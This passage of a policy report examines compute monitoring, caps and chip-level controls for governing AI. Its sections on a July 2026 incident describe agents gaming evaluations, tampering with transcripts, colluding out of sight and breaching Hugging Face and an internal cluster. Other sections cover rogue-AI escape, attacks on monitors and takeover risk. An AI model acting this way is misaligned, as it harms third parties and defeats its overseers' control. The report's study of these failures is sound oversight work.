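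3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, likely errors and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It also describes a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it did not count as capabilities work.
4. The outside auditor checks the report.

Dean and Larsen illustrate the second part with an example company, before and after it moves its compute:

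| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, with the results later used for training | 2% | 1% |
| Programs that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Other research and development, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Capabilities work, including the customer work that feeds back into training, falls from 66 to 20 per cent of compute. Most of the freed compute goes to customers, so the company can still earn money from it.

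Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a somewhat stricter cap of 15 per cent, starting in January 2027, would delay the "intelligence explosion", the period in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They say that a year is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and that they are not very confident in any detail of the proposal.

The estimate depends on how research speed responds to compute. Larsen's earlier best guess was that a developer with a tenth of the research compute would take about six times as long to get through this period. If smaller cuts follow the same pattern, a cut from 66 to 15 per cent would make the period about three times as long. The estimate of a one-year delay would then be about right if the period would otherwise last five or six months. If the explosion were slower, the same cap would cause a longer delay.

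The cap's effect also depends on when it starts and how much research falls outside it. In the August version, the cap started once AI could fully automate software engineering. Companies had to use 70 per cent of their compute for customers and 25 per cent for published safety research, which left 5 per cent for capabilities. The AI Futures Project assumed that the safety research would improve capabilities as much as spending another 5 per cent of compute on them, so the effective cap was 10 per cent.

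A cap on research's share of compute also becomes weaker as companies buy more chips. If a company's compute grew 3.3-fold a year, the recent worldwide rate, 15 per cent of it would after about 15 months be as much compute as 66 per cent was at the start. Rivals would be growing too, and research gets harder as it advances, but a fixed percentage would not hold research at a fixed speed.

The disclosures need no new hardware, so companies could start soon, but auditors would depend heavily on each company's own logs. Dean and Larsen expect companies to look for loopholes, such as labelling capabilities work as something else or running it on outside computers. They think extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of all the company's compute, a company that reports using 15 per cent for capabilities research might be using 21 per cent. Network taps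 and power measurements could help auditors find jobs missing from the logs, but people would still have to decide what counts as capabilities research.

In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that nearly every plan for slowing AI development needs such checks, because a company could otherwise use compute hidden from auditors to break any rule. Lifland also prefers limits on research to limits on training runs alone, partly because rivals could steal any algorithmic improvements made while large runs were paused.

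Another option is a deployment lag, under which companies could do AI research only with models at least, say, nine months old. This would delay when a model became capable enough to sabotage research or give its successor its own aims. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge the compute cap about as good or slightly better, but think a combination would be best. The cap slows research immediately, while the lag has more effect later.

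Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects governments to try pacing but objects that nobody has settled what it means and that many proposed mechanisms are flawed. Other critics worry that China would catch up if only American companies slowed down. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, replies that America's main advantage is about nine times as much AI compute, rather than a few months' lead in research. That advantage would survive a modest delay as long as export controls worked.

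### Weights that leave the developer

Monitoring that only observes would do little here, because it might not reveal that someone had copied the weights until the copy was running elsewhere. A network tap might detect a terabyte leaving a data centre, unless the thief sent it slowly or carried it out on a drive.

Encryption that lets only approved devices run the model is the one chip-level measure that would prevent this. Aarne and Petrie compare the result to a wall around a group of trusted machines. A developer could protect its own models this way without waiting for a treaty, which makes it a good early use of the hardware. But the encryption would not stop a model from doing harm over an ordinary network connection while running on approved devices.

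### Agents on the developer's own computers

The July 2026 incident at OpenAI is a good test case because the agents began in jobs the company had approved. In May, agents in training runs that were meant to have no contact with one another began leaving notes in a shared internal service for installing software. Some also got onto the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says an internal team saw some of this in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation. According to OpenAI's technical report, the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. After an outage in early July, the company rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the notes, and resumed its evaluations.

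Within about a day the agents had a new message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and they mainly seemed to be trying to learn how the evaluation scored their work so that they could fool it. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board.

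Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing that OpenAI's agents were responsible. On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. An alert that day prompted the investigation, and on 20 July OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion.

Most forms of compute monitoring would have shown nothing wrong. The chips were running models in an evaluation, as declared, and a power meter would have shown inference. If inspectors had re-run a sample, the declared model should have reproduced the recorded output. The attack would also have stayed far below a compute cap of 10²⁶ operations. Even if it had occupied 1,000 H100-class chips for three days at 40 per cent utilisation, it would have used about 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the cap.

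Reading what the agents wrote would have worked better. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these evaluations. If there were 30,000, the 1,200 on the message board were 4 per cent of them, and a random sample of 57 transcripts would have had a 90 per cent chance of including at least one of theirs. But inspectors would have had to sample this evaluation separately, because a sample of all the company's work would probably have missed it. They would also have had to notice that the agents had strayed from their task, which is harder when the test asks agents to break into software.

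OpenAI already had programs that read its models' chains of thought, but it was not running them on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the current version of these programs would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Dean and Larsen's logs record which jobs each monitoring program covers, so an auditor could have listed the unmonitored evaluations weeks before the attack. This may be the most useful thing outside monitoring could have done, and it requires only good records and a rule about which jobs need a monitor.

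OpenAI has since introduced such a rule. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that by November the company was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involve tools. It had also concluded that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

Agents might also start their own jobs, so inspectors could look for computing that isn't part of any declared job. In July, OpenAI's staff shut down six workloads that the agents had created. Checks that leave several per cent of a data centre's capacity unexplained would not have found those workloads, but they would be more likely to find agents that had taken over thousands of chips to train a successor.

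Compute monitoring could have been more useful after the incident. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold. Rivals had to take the company's word for this. Chip-level checks are best at detecting large training runs, so a verified pause might have made it easier for other companies to pause too.

### An AI that is already running elsewhere

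Once an AI is running on other people's computers, its developer can no longer switch it off. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND Corporation paper, considers three extreme responses: damaging electronics with a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, shutting down the global internet, and sending specialised "tool AI" against the rogue system. According to a summary by Deep News, *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), the paper found that none of the three is reliable and that all could do enormous damage themselves.

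Officials might not know at first what they were fighting. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack. About a week into the game, they learned that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents spreading through the world's digital infrastructure with no known motives. One of the main needs was to work out who was responsible. Chip registers and signed records could help, because investigators could rule out owners who could show what their chips were running and concentrate on the rest.

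Expiring licences offer a less destructive way to shut an AI down. If the authority stopped renewing the licences of affected chips, the AI would lose the use of those chips as their allowances ran out. This would take up to about 12 days in the earlier example of a licence for 10²¹ operations.

The authority would need to know which chips to cut off, though. An escaped AI might rent servers under a false name, and the honest company that owned them would keep renewing its licences. Refusing to renew any licences would stop the AI on all licensed chips, but it would also cut off the hospitals, banks and cyber-defenders that use them. Licences for particular models would avoid this, but they are still only an idea.

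Licences also would not affect the roughly 20 million H100 equivalents already in use without them. If an AI got hold of 0.1 per cent of these and each copy needed eight GPUs, it could run 2,500 copies. So licences could probably keep an escaped AI from growing very large if most new chips had them and the authority acted quickly, but they could not ensure that every copy was gone.

### A model that breaks no rules

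The July incident also shows how a model can become dangerous even when an inspector could find no violation in its training. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and found that agents increasingly looked for hidden files and tested the limits of their environment as the run went on. The training sometimes rewarded them for this. Serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents also became more common.

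Even if inspectors had perfectly verified this run's code, data, scoring and amount of compute, the model would still have learned the same habits, because the approved process rewarded them. A rule could ban rewards for known kinds of cheating, but OpenAI discovered some of these kinds only by searching old records with the incident in mind.

Even full records did not make the cause of the intrusion clear at first. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first understood it mainly as a security issue, and only later as the result of models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. An outside inspector with only a short statement of compliance would have had much less evidence to work from.

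These agents also wrote openly about cheating and deception in their chains of thought. A model that kept its harmful aims out of its written reasoning could follow every compute rule and pass its evaluations while waiting to act on them. Compute monitoring could limit how much compute such a model had and how fast its successors arrived, but it could not reveal what the model planned to do.

### Attacks on the monitor

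A capable AI may try to defeat the systems that monitor it. In July the agents put a lot of work into altering their own transcripts because they wrongly believed the scorer would read them. METR found small, successful alterations in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two accounts may refer to different records, but either way the agents were already looking for ways to falsify evidence.

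Future attempts could be much larger. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* considers a plan in which states would destroy the data centres of anyone who broke an AI agreement. It warns that a violator could have millions of expert-level AIs search the verification system for weaknesses, and that detecting a violation after several days might be too late. It suggests training AIs worldwide to refuse this kind of work, although this depends on the training working.

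The people and AI systems that judge the evidence are also targets. One agent in the July attack stopped because it recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first carried on as if it had received permission. An AI inspector that reads a suspect model's output could be misled in a similar way, and so could a tired human. Crude rules that only count operations have an advantage here, because persuasion doesn't affect the count.

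The usual defence is several independent checks, so that an attacker has to beat all of them. If three checks each missed 10 per cent of attacks, and their failures were unrelated, only 0.1 per cent of attacks would get past all three. If all three relied on the same flawed software, the figure could be as high as 10 per cent. OpenAI now recommends overlapping controls that do not depend on one another, after its agents got around their isolation through a service many of them shared.

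Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program does what its specification requires, could remove many of the flaws an AI would look for. Aarne and Petrie think it suits the guarantee processor's firmware and logical design, but not the physical enclosure. It also can't protect against a mistake in the specification or an official who hands over the signing keys. The most secure design would probably be a small, formally verified device that does something simple, such as counting or hashing. People and AI systems would then use its records to make the harder judgments.

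Such records could also make warnings easier to trust. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and the company twice invited them back to give them more data after they asked about gaps. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, though METR says the report notes every removal that was important to its conclusions. If a device had hashed the agents' transcripts as they were written, METR could have checked whether the set was complete and unaltered. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have outsiders investigate or review the most serious ones. METR has documented dozens more incidents, across all the major AI companies.

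### What a delay is worth

Monitoring helps against loss of control mainly by giving people more time. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* supports slowing down for this reason, but rejects the view that safety researchers should more or less give up technical work to campaign for restraint. A delay is useful only if people use it to learn how to make AI safe or to build institutions that can keep AI under control.

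In an illustrative example from the AI Futures Project, AI developed at full speed takes 18 months to go from automating all coding to outperforming top experts at nearly everything, with a 75 per cent chance of an irreversible takeover. Rules that let companies advance only when assessors judged the risk acceptable might reduce that chance to around 40 per cent. With three leading companies, each would still run a risk of about 1 per cent a month. The group is highly uncertain about how fast AI would advance and how hard it would be to make safe.

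The same group's reasoning implies that a fixed cap on research compute would help less, because most of the extra time would come early, while AI was still relatively weak. Extra time is more useful later, when the danger is greater and more capable AI could help with safety research.

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) uses an economic model to suggest that delay may not be the main benefit. In the model, a company can take compute for safety research from serving customers or from capabilities research. Taking it from customers, mostly early on, reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent without delaying any capability. If the chance at full speed is 25 per cent instead, it falls to 14. The best rule Gan tested that also slowed capabilities research reduced the chance by less than one additional percentage point.

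This is almost the opposite of Dean and Larsen's example, in which customers get most of the compute taken from research. But the result depends on Gan's assumptions that safety research reliably reduces risk and that a regulator limits how long any capability can be delayed. If safety research needs time for people to think and argue more than it needs chips, delay would be more useful than in Gan's model. Auditors could check either policy with the same disclosures. Dean and Larsen want governments to use the year their cap might gain to set up something more durable, such as Plan A.

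## Who would control the rules, and what would limit abuse?

A device that can stop a dangerous training run can also stop other computing. Suppose one government held the keys used to sign operating licences for most of the world's AI chips. In the earlier example, a licence ran out after about 12 days of continuous work, so the government could halt a rival's AI data centres in under two weeks by not signing new licences. Hospitals, banks and armies that depended on AI would lose it at the same time.

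Control over the rules could be worse because it is less visible. An update could slow the type of chip that a rival mostly uses, or make every device report what its owner runs. It could also change who approves the next update. Petrie and Aarne include that option to keep the system flexible, but it would let whoever controlled one update shut everyone else out of later ones. A government could also use these powers against its own citizens, for instance by refusing licences to a newspaper that criticised it. Even if every government behaved well, a thief or hacker who found one flaw could exploit it on every chip, because all the chips would share the same mechanism.

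Aarne and Petrie accept much of this and write that a global regime would have "significant potential for abuse in many ways". Their main answer is a procedure for changing the rules.

### How the chips would accept a new rule

In the basic version, a few major states or blocs act as approvers. The factory puts each approver's public key into the guarantee processor, which installs new rules only if all the approvers have signed them. Any approver can therefore veto a change.

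If every approver must agree, the most risk-tolerant one sets the limit. If there is no cap yet, and the strictest caps that three blocs would each accept are 10²⁵, 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP, the strictest cap they would all sign is 10²⁷. Adding approvers makes abuse harder, but it also makes agreement slower and the likely rules looser. Smaller states could share one approver's seat, which would give them a reason to join.

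The alternative is voting, where an update needs k of n votes. A state then needs n − k + 1 votes to block an update alone, so with ten votes and a threshold of seven, it needs four. (Aarne and Petrie give n − k, which is one too few, since a state with three votes leaves the others with the seven they need.) The others could combine against any state with fewer votes than that, perhaps to make it share its technology. Major states would therefore probably insist on enough votes to block updates, which would give them the same veto as approvers. Large companies might also have the leverage to negotiate for votes, which would worry people who already think those companies are too powerful.

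Petrie and Aarne would vary the number of signatures a change requires. Replacing the whole system might take a supermajority, while moving a cap within an agreed range might take fewer.

New rules would achieve little if owners could decline to install them, so each set of rules expires, say after three months. The first versions might last only one month so that engineers could fix bugs quickly. When a device's rules expire, it locks until its owner installs current ones. But expiry also lets any approver threaten to lock all the chips by refusing to sign new rules. An approver that had secretly unlocked its own chips would gain the most from such a lockout. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a smaller number of approvers extend the existing rules when the full group cannot agree on new ones.

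### When one of three blocs says no

Suppose new rules need signatures from blocs A, B and C. The current rules cap training at 10²⁶ FLOP and expire on 31 March. After a serious incident in February, A and B propose lowering the cap to 10²⁵. C refuses to sign, so the chips reject the new rules. Whether the current cap still applies on 1 April depends on how many signatures an extension needs.

| Signatures needed to extend the old rules | What the chips do on 1 April | Who has the leverage |
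|---|---|---|
| One | Keep running under the old cap, because C can extend it alone | Any bloc that is happy with the old rules |
| Two | Keep running if A or B joins C in extending; lock if both refuse | A and B, if they stick together |
| Three | Lock unless all three extend | Any bloc willing to see every chip stop |

Requiring two signatures looks like the least bad choice, but A and B can use their leverage over C only by threatening to stop their own chips too, and C may not believe them. They could also make the threat for worse reasons than safety. Aarne and Petrie note that some people might welcome such leverage if it led to safer development or a fairer sharing of AI's benefits.

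If updates needed only two votes out of three, the lower cap would pass over C's objection, and C would have to install it by 31 March or its chips would stop working. C would probably not have filled its data centres with such chips under that rule.

Easy extensions can also fail without anyone noticing. If one signature is enough for an extension, C could sign the new rules but secretly extend the old ones for some of its own data centres. The chips there could not detect that newer rules existed. Requiring two signatures would help. So would having chips attest which version they run, although C could claim that some chips were lost in transit. A third remedy is to keep each approver's key inside a guarantee processor that numbers every signature and refuses to make two that conflict, but the details still need research. Petrie and Aarne point out that proving an update was signed is trivial,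 but proving that one was *not* signed would probably take evidence from every device that holds the key.

### Limits on what later rules can do

It would be drastic for chips to lock whenever a negotiation failed. Aarne and Petrie would prefer expired devices to fall back on a baseline ruleset, which they compare to a bill of rights. It would allow any computation on a small enough cluster with limited network bandwidth, and perhaps some approved work, such as running models that the authorities had already accepted as safe.

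If the baseline allowed clusters of 1,000 H100-class chips at 40 per cent utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take

10²⁶ ÷ (1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁸ seconds, or about eight years.

When A and B let the old rules lapse, frontier training would stop, but a hospital could keep using its models. States might also object less to being outvoted if they could always return to the baseline, though a major power probably wouldn't accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely.

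Aarne and Petrie expect the baseline to be very hard to build into early devices. If they are right, protection would be weakest in the first years, when nobody would yet know how the approvers behave. The baseline would also make loss of control harder to prevent, because it would protect an escaped AI running on eight chips as well as it would protect a hospital.

Another idea is to restrict what future rules may do. A treaty can easily prohibit rules that disadvantage a particular state, but nobody knows how to write that prohibition as a program. A simpler restriction is a ratchet, which allows the rules to change only by becoming more permissive. Designers could achieve this by making updates voluntary, since owners would install only those that gave them more freedom. Owners would then not have to worry that a later update would make their chips send reports to a government.

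A ratchet that only allows rules to be loosened would prevent tightening them in response to a new danger. Aarne and Petrie think it could work if the rules began very strict, perhaps after a major incident, with a ban on all computing above a moderate FLOP threshold and exceptions added over time. Even then, a ratchet would work poorly with a compute cap, because the cap must be lowered regularly as algorithms improve, and the ratchet would forbid that.

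One argument for keeping the veto is that if advanced AI could endanger everyone, nobody should develop it without the consent of all the major parties. Aarne and Petrie think this would be most workable if the veto covered only chips used for research, while chips that serve customers ran under a baseline set of rules.

### Why a rival might trust the device

All of these procedures assume that the device follows them. Starting from an open design, such as the OpenTitan security chip, can build confidence that it does, because anyone can inspect the plans. But a published design can contain a weakness that only its creator understands. People have long suspected the US National Security Agency (NSA) of weakening two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG, in this way.

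Rivals could instead develop the device together, with each side justifying every design choice to the others. Anyone trying to hide a weakness would then need a convincing false reason for the choice that created it. Aarne and Petrie think joint development matters most for the secure enclosure, because engineers have far less practice at verifying physical defences than at verifying code.

If the two sides cannot cooperate that closely, each could supply its own guarantee processor, built to the same specification. Everything would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Both sides would need to protect the part that compares the outputs, perhaps by placing one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. Countries outside the blocs could trust the result as long as the two did not collude. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the extra cost might rise from 5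 to 10 per cent of the chip's price. However, either side could stop the other's chips by making its own processor give a different output.

Each bloc could also build the enclosures around the other's chips, so each would want to make them hard to break. Swapping guarantee processors would not be safe, because one bloc might hide a flaw in the licensing mechanism and later use it to restrict the other.

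Any design requires someone to monitor the chip factory. Aarne and Petrie propose locking manufacturing machines to the approved design and requiring an international body's permission to make anything else. Each major bloc would have staff on site. Finished chips would go to randomly chosen laboratories for testing by someone other than the manufacturer, and intelligence agencies would earn rewards for breaking the process. A saboteur would have to alter the machines unnoticed, steer the bad chips to a corrupt laboratory and evade the final random inspections, which sounds very difficult. But getting permission for the inspectors may be difficult too, since one Taiwanese company makes almost all advanced chips and China would presumably want people inside its plants.

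Cankaya's design for MIRI avoids this problem because each side relies on its own computers instead of a shared chip. The design also prevents one kind of abuse, because its network tap only records hashes and cannot shut down a data centre. The remaining danger is that secrets could leak, and the design requires a permanent foreign presence at the site.

### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

Governments and companies are already fighting over control of chips, though the immediate issue is smuggling. In 2025, US congressman Bill Foster was preparing a bill that would direct regulators to require tracking of exported chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up. Foster said Nvidia's products already contained much of the tracking technology, and independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed.

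China's internet regulator soon used such statements. On 31 July 2025 it summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor" risks in the H20, a less powerful chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. According to TRT World (2025), the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking and said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. The United States had let Nvidia resume H20 sales only about two weeks earlier (CTV News, *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*). Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) explains that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law. By December, however, The National (2025) was citing media reports that China had blocked imports of the chip because of the investigation.

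Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and in August 2025 it also rejected the idea of adding them. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a built-in off-switch is a single point of failure that hackers could exploit. Its main precedent is the Clipper Chip, which the NSA introduced in 1993 to encrypt communications while giving the government access. Researchers found fundamental flaws in the chip, and the government's access deterred users. Nvidia compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. The company accepts optional software that the customer controls, such as performance monitoring tools.

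Part of this criticism does not apply to the flexHEG proposals, which involve a device that the owner knows about and whose design is public. Buyers also already depend on one company's key, because Nvidia's chips run only firmware that Nvidia has signed. But owners can normally decide whether to install an update, and a chip with expiring rules takes that choice away. The signing key also remains a single point of failure, because publishing the design would not stop someone from misusing a stolen key.

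Nvidia has since changed its approach to tracking considerably. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* reports that when Nvidia described its fleet-monitoring software in December 2025, customers could choose whether to use it. In March 2026, Nvidia's industry association called the tracking requirements in Foster's Chip Security Act "potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that of course they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which cites MIT Technology Review. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia made the software compulsory for cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers* reports that the software lets these companies prove the location of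 their chips in audits by the US Commerce Department.

Three days later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he presents the software as a way to detect smuggling and says that no company can stop it alone. The statement does not mention kill switches.

China's recent complaints have been broader. In November 2026, when asked about a university's reported purchase of Nvidia chips, a foreign ministry spokesperson accused the United States of overstretching the concept of national security (Global Times, *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions*, 2026).

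Reporting a chip's location is very different from switching it off, so Nvidia has not contradicted itself on kill switches. But it offered optional, user-controlled software as the acceptable alternative, and many foreign customers must now accept that software as a condition of business. The arrangement also has one company collecting evidence for one government, with no foreign approver and no veto. A Chinese official who distrusted the H20 in 2025 would have little reason to trust it more now. The episode suggests that a manufacturer can lose a market because of suspicion alone.

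### Privacy and trade secrets

A guarantee processor that monitors everything entering and leaving an AI chip could access patients' records, a company's training methods or a ministry's plans, so its firmware must release only the agreed statement.

Aarne and Petrie reply that the devices would allow deliberate verification but not arbitrary surveillance. The chip's user would always know what the device was proving and could refuse, for example if the demand was illegal. Enforcement would apply only to specialised AI chips, not to personal phones or computers, and states could write these limits into their laws or constitutions. A government set on spying also has easier ways to do it.

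The right to refuse gives weaker protection than it appears to. Under a treaty that treats silence as a sign of cheating, refusing could bring sanctions. The person with the most to lose may also be a cloud customer, in which case the provider decides whether to refuse. The approvers' veto mainly protects states from each other. Three governments that distrust one another might still agree on an update that let each of them watch its own citizens.

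Trade secrets can leak through answers that look harmless. Suppose an inspector may ask only whether a training run stayed below a given number of operations. If the inspector can choose a new number each time, ten answers can narrow the range of possible totals to 1/1,024 of its original size. A treaty would therefore have to fix the questions in advance, or at least limit how many an inspector may ask.

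Ordinary monitoring data can also reveal what chips are being used for. Nvidia's fleet software records power use and temperature as well as location, and classifiers can often recognise training from sensor readings like these. Data collected to find smuggled chips could therefore, in principle, show when a foreign company was training a model.

Finally, in defense of flexHEGs, Aarne and Petrie argue that governments will adopt something like these devices only if they come to see AI as comparable in danger to nuclear technology, and that such governments would impose some kind of oversight anyway. A shared device could make that oversight more private and less dependent on one country. This argument is persuasive if the choice is between a treaty and unilateral American controls, but less so if a government installs the devices during a scare and its successors keep them for other purposes.

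### Shut-off at someone's discretion, or fixed rules?

A ruleset applies the same test to every chip, whereas a licensing authority can single out one owner without giving a reason. That makes licences easier to abuse, but also more useful in an emergency, because nobody has to define the danger in code beforehand. Fixed rules can also be unfair if they are written to hurt a particular country's chips. A region lock falls between the two, because a chip runs only if it can show that it is close to an approved server. The servers' owner can therefore exclude a place but cannot choose among the devices there.

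Aarne and Petrie would limit the abuse of licences by letting chips accept one from any of several major states, so a chip would stop only if all of them refused. But Petrie's embedded off-switch proposal would require several parties to sign each licence, so that one stolen key cannot unlock everything. Requiring more signatures makes a licence easier to block, which weakens the first safeguard.

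Suppose that in a given year each of three blocs has a 5 per cent chance of having its key stolen and a 5 per cent chance of unfairly refusing to sign, and that these events are all independent.

| Signatures a licence needs | Chance that thieves can unlock the chips | Chance of an unfair shut-off |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 14.3% | 0.01% |
| Two of three | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Three of three | 0.01% | 14.3% |

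Requiring two of three signatures is a weaker compromise than it looks, because political refusals are unlikely to be independent. Two allied blocs might well refuse together, and the third would then lose the use of its chips. Requiring only one signature would prevent this, but a bloc could then keep its own chips running after an AI had escaped onto them because it did not believe the warning.

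Devices that only verify and report avoid most of these problems because they cannot shut anyone off. Aarne and Petrie also expect greater stability from this approach, which is another reason to start with it. Discretionary shut-off is the hardest power to justify, at least until several rival states share the keys and have tested what happens when one refuses to sign.

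## What do governments and companies already require?

No known law requires an AI chip to report what it is computing. Developers have to report some of their training figures, and some data centres need a licence to serve Chinese companies. Chip exporters may soon have to show where their chips went. Enforcing safety rules by monitoring compute would require all of this information, but governments want the chip location checks mainly to catch smugglers. The laws that address loss of control rely heavily on what developers report about themselves.

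### Compute thresholds

Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP counts as a systemic risk unless its developer can show otherwise. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Developers can show that they comply by following an official code of practice, which lists loss of control among four risks they must always assess.

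Ten thousand H100-class chips at 40 per cent utilisation reach the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 29 days, and training Grok 4 took 50 times that much compute. Ansari points out that the threshold is fixed while frontier training runs keep growing. The Commission can change the threshold, but the Act has no formula for updating it automatically. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise it to 10²⁶ and review it regularly.

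The EU threshold only determines which developers have extra duties, so raising it would spare regulators from supervising models that have become ordinary. A treaty cap on compute, by contrast, would have to fall as algorithms improve.

The developer supplies the compute figure. If the developer with 10,000 chips reported 30 per cent utilisation instead of 40, it would declare 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and appear to be under the threshold. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate models itself, and its power to fine developers under these rules began in August 2026. But it gets no independent count of the compute from any device in the data centre.

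The United States had a similar reporting rule for about 15 months. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about their training runs above 10²⁶ operations, their protections for the model weights, and their safety test results. Companies also had to report any cluster that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second and had links faster than 100 gigabits a second. It takes about 100,000 H100 chips to perform 10²⁰ operations a second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari thinks it showed that governments can run such a reporting system, although nobody tested the reported figures against a developer trying to cheat.

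Some states have since passed their own laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of these models. All developers of covered models have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute threshold and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

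California's definition of an incident includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This addresses loss of control inside a laboratory more directly than a compute threshold does. It is debatable whether the behaviour of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 would qualify. The agents injured nobody, and they were in an evaluation, though not one designed to make them deceive OpenAI.

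Britain has no compute threshold. Its AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with their developers, who could stop cooperating. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and Britain all rely on compute figures that developers report themselves. None of them has an independent technical way to confirm those figures or detect unreported training runs.

### Checks on cloud customers

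A developer that rents chips leaves records with the cloud company. The 2023 order would have made American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, much as banks do. Ansari describes a more targeted proposal by Egan and Heim, in which a cloud company adds up each customer's chip-hours and raises a warning when the total reaches set fractions of a legal threshold. The company would not need to look at the customer's code or data.

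At 40 per cent utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million H100-hours. If the first warning came at 10 per cent of that, or 6.9 million hours, a customer who divided the work equally among 11 cloud companies would never trigger it. To detect this, the companies would have to share their totals or report them to a regulator who could add them up. Splitting the run would also make it less efficient, even if nobody noticed.

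The newest American rule also involves checking customers, but its purpose is to support export controls. Chinese companies that cannot buy the best chips can rent them in other countries. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that administers export controls, issued the rule to stop such rentals from undermining the limits on shipments. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. It took effect on 19 November (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. Nvidia says it is applying the rule worldwide.

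The licence requirement depends on who the customer is, so a data centre might need a licence to run weather forecasts for a Chinese company but not to train a dangerous model for an American one. The rule could still be useful for safety later, because an operator that has to know who owns its customers and roughly how much compute they use already has much of the information it would need to report large training runs.

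### Finding out where a chip is

The other way to evade the export controls is to smuggle chips. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Chips often pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before they reach the user, and smugglers can use any of these sales to hide a diversion.

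As Rahman suggested for a chip registry, a government could check a chip's location by timing its replies to a server in a known place. The chip signs each reply with its secret key. If the reply arrives after time t, the chip's distance d from the server is at most

d ≤ c × t ÷ 2,

where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second. The division by 2 accounts for the return journey.

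Suppose a chip is meant to be in Kuala Lumpur, and a server there receives its reply after 4 milliseconds. The chip must be within 600 kilometres of the server. It cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. The chip is probably much closer than 600 kilometres, since light travels about a third slower in optical fibre and cables rarely run straight.

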